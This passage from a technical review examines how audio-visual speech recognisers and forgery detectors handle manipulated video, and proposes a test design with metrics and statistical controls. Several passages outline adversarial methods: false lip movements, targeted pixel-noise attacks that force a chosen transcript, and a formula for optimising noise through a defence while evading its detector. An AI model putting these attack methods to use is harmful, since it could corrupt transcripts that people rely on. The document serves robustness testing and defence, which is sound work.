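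The training data probably explains much of this. In the training set, replaced speech always came with an edited picture, so the shared detector could learn to treat replaced speech as a sign of an edited picture. More varied training data might reduce the problem. But a detector that keeps the two streams fully separate can't detect a mismatch between two genuine recordings.

A detector that flags the wrong stream could be worse for a recogniser than no detector. If the voice were forged but the detector flagged the video, a recogniser that dropped the flagged stream would discard the genuine lip movements and rely entirely on the forged voice.

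General audio-visual language models also do poorly when asked whether a video is authentic. On AV-FABLE, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. But simple classifiers trained on Qwen3-Omni's internal features could tell edited moments from unedited ones with an AUC of 0.908 for sound and 0.808 for picture, so the features contained useful evidence that the model's written answers didn't reflect.

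### Rare attacks and false alarms

When manipulation is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose it catches 95% of manipulated clips and raises a false alarm on 5% of genuine ones, and that one clip in 1,000 is manipulated. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

In a set of 100,000 clips, the detector catches 95 of the 100 manipulated ones but also flags 4,995 genuine ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. If one clip in ten were manipulated, as might happen on a platform under attack, about 68% of its alarms would be correct with the same error rates.

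Lowering the false-alarm rate matters more here than raising the detection rate. Catching every manipulated clip would leave the share of correct alarms at about 2%, but cutting false alarms to 1% would raise it to about 9%. Zong and colleagues' best detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, with three false alarms on 320 real clips. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.7%, which would make between 3% and 23% of alarms correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one real clip in 1,050.

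Some false alarms from a forgery detector would be useful for transcription. In a dubbed film or a video call with a frozen picture, the lips don't match the voice even though neither is an attack, and a recogniser may do better without the video. A detector for this purpose needs to find video that would make the transcript worse, whether or not it is forged.

### What to do after an alarm

The obvious response to a detected mismatch is to drop the video and transcribe from the sound alone. If the sound is intact, the error rate is then no higher than that of sound-only recognition. An attacker also can no longer use false lip movements to control the words in the transcript.

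If a system drops the video when it detects a mismatch, its recogniser must work well on sound alone, since blank frames can cause errors of their own. Chang and colleagues designed a recogniser for missing video by placing an audio-visual model on top of a complete sound-only model and skipping the upper part when there was no video. In one version, they trained the sound-only part first and then froze it, which guarantees that losing the video never makes the system worse than the sound-only model. A mismatch detector could trigger the same switch, but they tested only missing video, not false lip movements.

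The cost of a false alarm depends on how much the genuine video would have helped. Let $\pi$ be the share of manipulated clips, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Let $W_m$ be the WER on manipulated clips when the recogniser uses the video, $W_a$ the WER from sound alone and $W_{av}$ the WER with genuine video. If alarms are equally likely on easy and hard clips, dropping the video after an alarm lowers the average WER only when

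$$\pi d\,(W_m - W_a) > (1-\pi) f\,(W_a - W_{av})$$

In AV-HuBERT's published results, the WER on clean LRS3 speech was 1.6% from sound alone and 1.4% with video. With the detector in the example, dropping the video would reduce errors on average if manipulation raised the WER above about 12%. With babble at 0 dB, the two rates were 15.7% and 5.8%, and the WER on manipulated clips would have to exceed about 540%. A system meant to limit total errors should therefore require much stronger evidence of a mismatch before it drops the video in noise than in clean speech. Total errors aren't always the right measure, though, because one false sentence in a court recording may matter more than many small errors elsewhere.

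In heavy noise, an attacker who only wanted a bad transcript could also exploit the system's response to a detected mismatch. Obviously wrong lips would trigger the detector, and the recogniser would then lose the visual information it needed. With a competing speaker, that loss would raise AV-HuBERT's WER by more than 34 points.

A system could instead produce a sound-only transcript and an audio-visual one, and mark the words on which they differ. If the first has "pat" and the second has "fat", a person can check that moment of the recording. Genuine video would then still be useful after a false alarm, but live captioning might leave no time for the check.

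Noise can also make a detector less accurate. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, strong noise in the soundtrack cut the share of manipulated videos that their detector caught from 58.2% to 30.1%, while false alarms rose from 2.7% to 4.3%. Noisy sound hardly affected Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector on FakeAVCeleb, but the fakes in that dataset cover whole clips, which makes them easier to find. A second voice may cause a different problem, because the on-screen speaker's lips match only part of the soundtrack. A detector that compares the lips with the whole soundtrack might then flag genuine video in the conditions where video is most useful for recognising speech.

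These detectors were designed for forensics, and none of the studies placed one inside a recogniser and measured the transcripts after an alarm. Ma, Petridis and Pantic came closest. They tested a SyncNet-based detector on attacks against speech recognisers, but measured only how well it found the attacks. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists their method among defences, most of which examine only sound.

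Some components of such a system already exist. Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2023), in *AV-Lip-Sync+*, ran AV-HuBERT's encoder on the sound alone, the lips alone and both together, and used the frame-by-frame difference between the sound-only and lip-only results to help detect fakes. A recogniser built on AV-HuBERT could do the same with two extra passes through its encoder. It couldn't rely on the combined features alone because, as Koutlis and Papadopoulos point out, a joint encoder can use one stream to fill in what the other lacks, hiding the mismatch. Shahzad and colleagues retrained the encoder for detection but didn't test whether it could still transcribe speech.

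## How should robustness to manipulated video be tested?

A good test would keep the sound of each recording the same, change only the video, and compare the transcripts. It would need separate scores for how much genuine video improves the transcript, how much altered video worsens it, and how often the recogniser transcribes the words mouthed in the altered video instead of those spoken in the audio. Published studies supply most of the methods, but each covers only a few kinds of altered video. AVRobustBench, a broad benchmark of damaged sound and picture, doesn't test transcription.

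### AVRobustBench

In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) simultaneously damaged the sound and picture of each test clip from four existing datasets.

- AudioSet-2C has 16,742 clips in 527 classes of sound event.
- VGGSound-2C has 14,046 clips in 309 classes.
- Kinetics-2C has 3,111 clips of 32 human actions.
- EpicKitchens-2C has 205 first-person videos of kitchen tasks, about seven minutes long on average, in which the model must name a verb and a noun for each action.

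There are 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. Each kind pairs sound and picture damage that would occur together in real life. Rain streaks the frames while recorded rain plays over the soundtrack, and smoke greys the picture while an alarm sounds. In "interference", the frames rotate by up to 35 degrees and up to half of the sound drops out.

Every model did much worse on the most severely damaged clips. The language model VideoLLaMA 2 fell from 55.8% accuracy on clean VGGSound clips to an average of 33.8%. Thirty volunteers recognised about 89% of 30 badly damaged clips, but they chose from 20 labels rather than 309, so part of their advantage came from an easier task.

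For one model, CAV-MAE, the researchers also damaged the sound and the picture separately. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean | Picture damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-2C | 65.5 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 35.5 |
| Kinetics-2C | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 58.2 |

On both datasets, damaging the audio and video together lowered performance by about 30 points, more than the sum of the losses from damaging each alone. An intact stream evidently makes up for some of the damage to the other. A test that always damages both therefore can't measure the effect of altered video when the sound is intact.

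The benchmark also provides little information about robustness to false lip movements. Four of the six models tested on the first three datasets received only a single frame, so they couldn't have used mouth movements. False lip movements both hide evidence and support a different answer, while rain or smoke only hides evidence.

"Absolute robustness", a score used on AudioSet-2C, is one minus the drop in accuracy, so a model with little accuracy to lose scores well. Wav2CLIP had the highest score, 0.98, although its mean average precision fell from 3.1% to 1.7%. CAV-MAE scored 0.82, with a fall from 49.9% to 32.0%. A speech recogniser that ignored the lips would likewise appear perfectly robust to false lip movements, so a speech test should measure how much accurate video helps as well as how much manipulated video harms.

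Maharana and colleagues also tried methods that keep adapting a model to the test clips. One of them, TENT, lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound-2C from 35.5% to 19.1%. When TENT ran through all 15 kinds of damage without a reset, accuracy fell to 0.4%, about the level of guessing. Anyone testing a recogniser that adapts during use should reset it before each kind of video, or the order of the clips will affect the results.

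### Attack studies that can't be compared

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes robustness evaluation as fragmented, especially beyond image-text models. Of the 65 studies in its summary table, 58 involve images or video, but only 4 specifically target video and 9 involve audio. The attacker has no access to the model's internals in 36 studies and full access in 16. The rest give partial access or test several levels. The survey leaves out preprints and systems without a language model, such as AV-HuBERT, so these counts don't cover the whole field.

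"Attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. Wen and colleagues describe it as the share of wrong predictions after an attack, but their formula counts only outputs that match the attacker's target. *SoundBreak* counts any wrong answer. Suppose an attacker wants "billion" in place of "million" in 100 clips, and gets "billion" in 2 and some other wrong word in 48. The success rate is 50% if any wrong word counts, but 2% if only "billion" does.

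Tests on speech have different gaps. Jain and Harte compared datasets, so the words and voices changed along with the picture. Nachesa and colleagues kept the sound fixed but changed only the face. Kim and colleagues damaged the video in their CAV2vec tests but did not make the lips mouth different words.

### One soundtrack, seven kinds of video

The design below combines published methods, but none of the studies described so far used all of it. It pairs each recording with every kind of video in the table.

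| Video | How to make it | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leave out the video | What the sound alone supports |
| Matching | Use the original video | The help that genuine lips give |
| Frozen | Repeat one frame | Loss of movement |
| Covered | Paste a hand or object over the mouth | Partial loss of the lips |
| Another face, same words | Animate a new face to fit the original sound | An unfamiliar appearance |
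| Same face, other words | Redraw the mouth to fit a different sentence | Conflicting evidence |
| Optimised noise | Compute a small change to the pixels only | A deliberate attack on the network |

The soundtrack has to be identical, down to the last sample, across all seven kinds of video. Video editing software often recompresses the sound when it saves a file, so the tester should replace the saved soundtrack with the original. The tester should also mix in added noise only once for each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and use that mixture with all seven.

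Suitable audio conditions would be clean speech, babble at several signal-to-noise ratios from 10 dB down to −10 dB, and a competing speaker. Kim notes that damaged video can be especially harmful when the noise is at least as loud as the speech. Testing only in extreme noise would be a mistake, though, because false lip movements can do little further harm to a transcript that is already unusable.

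The "none" condition needs both the audio-visual recogniser without its video and a good recogniser trained on sound alone. Comparison with the first shows how the video affects the audio-visual model, and comparison with the second shows whether a user would be better off with the sound-only model.

In half of the clips with false lips, the lips could show a completely different sentence from the one in the audio, and in the other half they could differ by a single word. The single-word clips are closer to what a forger would want. The two words must look different on the lips, as "pat" and "fat" do.

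Tests with optimised noise should include both untargeted attacks and targeted attacks, which are meant to make the model output a sentence chosen beforehand. The targeted attacks should use open speech, such as LRS3's, rather than GRID's fixed sentences.

### Benefit, harm and following the lips

Let $W_{\text{sound}}$ be the word error rate (WER) from sound alone, $W_{\text{match}}$ the WER with matching video and $W_{\text{alt}}$ the WER with one kind of altered video, all at the same noise level. Then

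$$\text{benefit} = W_{\text{sound}} - W_{\text{match}}, \qquad \text{harm} = W_{\text{alt}} - W_{\text{sound}}$$

Jain and Harte already report the benefit for several of their datasets. The benefit and the harm add up to $W_{\text{alt}} - W_{\text{match}}$, the total increase in WER caused by the alteration. With babble at 0 dB, AV-HuBERT's published WER is 15.7% from sound alone and 5.8% with video, a benefit of 9.9 points. If some altered video produced a WER of 12%, the harm would be −3.7 points. The alteration would have raised the WER by 6.2 points, but the recogniser would still do better than with no video.

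The benefit of adding video, measured in percentage points of WER, depends heavily on how many errors a system makes from sound alone, so Lin and Harte recommend also reporting the effective SNR gain in decibels. The choice of recordings matters for the same reason. Kwak and colleagues found a clearer gap between sound-only and audio-visual systems on LRS-VoxMM than on LRS3, where both kinds of system make few errors.

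Neither benefit nor harm shows whether the lips controlled the transcript. For that, the tester lists the places where the voice and the false lips have different words, and calculates

$$\text{follow-the-lips rate} = \frac{\text{conflicting words transcribed as the lips show them}}{\text{all conflicting words}}$$

Some of these matches would occur anyway, because noisy sound can make "pat" come out as "fat" without any video. Suppose a clip collection has 200 conflicting words, and the recogniser writes the word on the lips 30 times with the false video and 8 times with no video. The rates are 15% and 4%, so the false video accounts for about 11 percentage points. For the remaining words, testers should count separately how often the recogniser writes the spoken word, a third word or no word, because AV-HuBERT often dropped the consonant in McGurk clips without writing the one on the lips.

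Inserted words, which have no counterpart in the voice, also need a separate count because they add to the harm without affecting the follow-the-lips rate. In *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, AV-HuBERT inserted nearly twice as many words as it substituted on unfamiliar footage.

The Shapley shares that Cappellazzo and colleagues calculated can't replace these scores, because they measure how much the video contributes when it matches the sound, not which word the model outputs when the two conflict.

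### An average that hides ruined transcripts

In this invented example, a recogniser transcribes 100 ten-word utterances in moderate noise. An animation program alters each video to show another face with matching lip movements. It draws 95 of the faces well and 5 badly.

| Utterances | Words | Errors, sound only | Errors, matching video | Errors, altered video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 drawn well | 950 | 95 | 38 | 38 |
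| 5 drawn badly | 50 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| All 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 88 |

The WER is 10.0% from sound alone, 4.0% with matching video and 8.8% with altered video. The average harm relative to sound alone is −1.2 points, so the altered video seems to help slightly. But in the five badly drawn utterances, it raises the WER from 10% to 100%, and the model gets no words right.

Adding up the improvements and the losses separately makes this visible. If utterance $i$ has $E_i^{\text{sound}}$ errors from sound alone and $E_i^{\text{alt}}$ with altered video, and $N$ is the total number of words, then

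$$\text{gross harm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; E_i^{\text{alt}} - E_i^{\text{sound}}\right)$$

In this example, the gross harm is 45 errors in 1,000 words, or 4.5 points, and the improvements total 5.7 points. A report could also give the share of utterances that got worse by more than, say, 30 points, which is 5% here.

Gross harm is never negative, so even harmless random changes in a transcript push it above zero. The tester should also calculate it for a second run of the unaltered video and count only the excess over that value. Some utterances will look bad by chance, so the results used to pick out the worst ones should not also be used as proof that they are vulnerable. Testing those recordings with a new set of alterations would show whether the damage recurs.

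If a test pairs each recording with 20 faces, the tester should also report the WER using the face that causes the most errors for each recording, since an attacker could choose that face.

### Ruling out other explanations

Any editing program leaves marks, such as a blurred edge around the mouth or a loss of detail from compression. The tester should therefore also run the original video through the same program, redrawing the speaker's mouth to fit the words actually spoken. Comparing results on this version with results on the one that shows other words isolates the effect of the words. Without this comparison, a rise in errors might be due to the recogniser handling redrawn mouths badly rather than to the mismatched lip movements.

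The opposite mistake is to credit a recogniser with resisting false lips that were unreadable. Wav2Lip's mouths move in time with the sound, but AV-HuBERT misread most of the words on them. A separate lip reader, which must not be the model under test or one that helped to train the animation program, should first confirm that the false lips show the intended words. Timing should be checked separately. *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026), which uses synthetic faces to train recognisers, measures how well the mouth's movement tracks the sound and compares this with the same clip after 50 random shifts of at least 1.2 seconds. If the false lips fail either check, a low follow-the-lips rate does not show that the recogniser resisted them.

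Since every recording appears with every kind of video, the tester can compare each utterance with itself. This removes most of the variation that comes from some utterances being harder than others. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the utterances' error rates under two conditions, $\rho$ is the correlation between them and $n$ is the number of utterances, the standard error of the average difference is

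$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}}$$

With 100 utterances, a standard deviation of 25 points in both conditions and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 points. Ignoring the pairing is equivalent to setting $\rho$ to zero, which raises the margin to 6.9 points. A real harm of 4 points would then not be statistically significant, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the altered video was safe.

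Confidence intervals can also be too narrow if clips from the same video or speaker are treated as independent. A few unusual speakers could then make a difference between two recognisers look statistically significant. Razlighi and colleagues' two main English test sets contain 1,365 noisy samples from only 51 source videos. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between videos, the samples carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. Razlighi and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole videos instead of single clips. *Beyond the Mouth* resamples by actor and reports a gain of 7.9 points from lower-face features at 0 dB, with an interval from 3.0 to 13.0 points.

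Confidence intervals matter just as much when an attack never succeeds. Zero successes in 100 attempts doesn't show that targeted control is impossible, because the true success rate could still be about 3%, which would be far too high for a service that transcribes millions of clips.

The test should include speakers and datasets that neither the recogniser nor the defence has seen in training. The five recognisers in *Assessing True Generalisability* all had WERs of 1.5% or less on LRS3, but at least 14.0% on new clips chosen to resemble it. Llama-AVSR also dropped from first to second, while Auto-AVSR, which had trained on footage from the same source as the new clips, rose from third to first. A ranking by robustness on LRS3 alone might therefore not hold on other datasets.

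Reporting results by clip length would also help. Whisper-Flamingo's WER on the new clips was 22.4% for those under three seconds and 8.3% for those of three to seven seconds, so the same model could score very differently on a collection of short commands than on one of long sentences. Llama-AVSR stopped after 32 tokens, so false lip movements late in a long clip could not have changed its transcript, and a test would wrongly count this as resistance to the manipulation.

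Optimised noise should be compared with random noise of the same size. If both raise the WER equally, the recogniser is merely sensitive to grainy video, and the result is not evidence that an attacker gains anything from knowing the recogniser's weights.

The hardest control is an attack designed against the defence. Jain and colleagues conclude that defences which clean up the input usually give only partial protection against an attacker who adapts to them. The tester should therefore calculate the noise through the entire system, including the mouth crop and the defence. If the defence makes random changes $r$ to the video, the attack should average over them:

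$$\max_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v}\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(F(x_a,\; D_r(x_v+\delta_v)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_r$ is the defence, and the other symbols are as in the earlier attack formulas. If a detector can switch the video off, the attack must also avoid triggering it. Testing a defence only against noise computed for the undefended recogniser shows at most that it stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

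An attack may also fail because it is weak. When the sound is clean, a recogniser might transcribe the words correctly whatever the video shows, so testers can't tell from a failure there whether the attack works. If the recogniser can read lips, they can try the same attack with the sound removed. If the attack still doesn't make the transcript worse, it is probably too weak, and the test can't support any claim that the full system is robust.

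Randomised smoothing avoids this dependence on the tester's skill. It runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and gives a statistical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the majority answer. Jain and colleagues report that such guarantees exist for the encoders of some image-and-text models but remain difficult to extend to fusion and to text generated one token at a time. The guarantees would also cover only small changes to the pixels, so false lip movements would still need a separate test.
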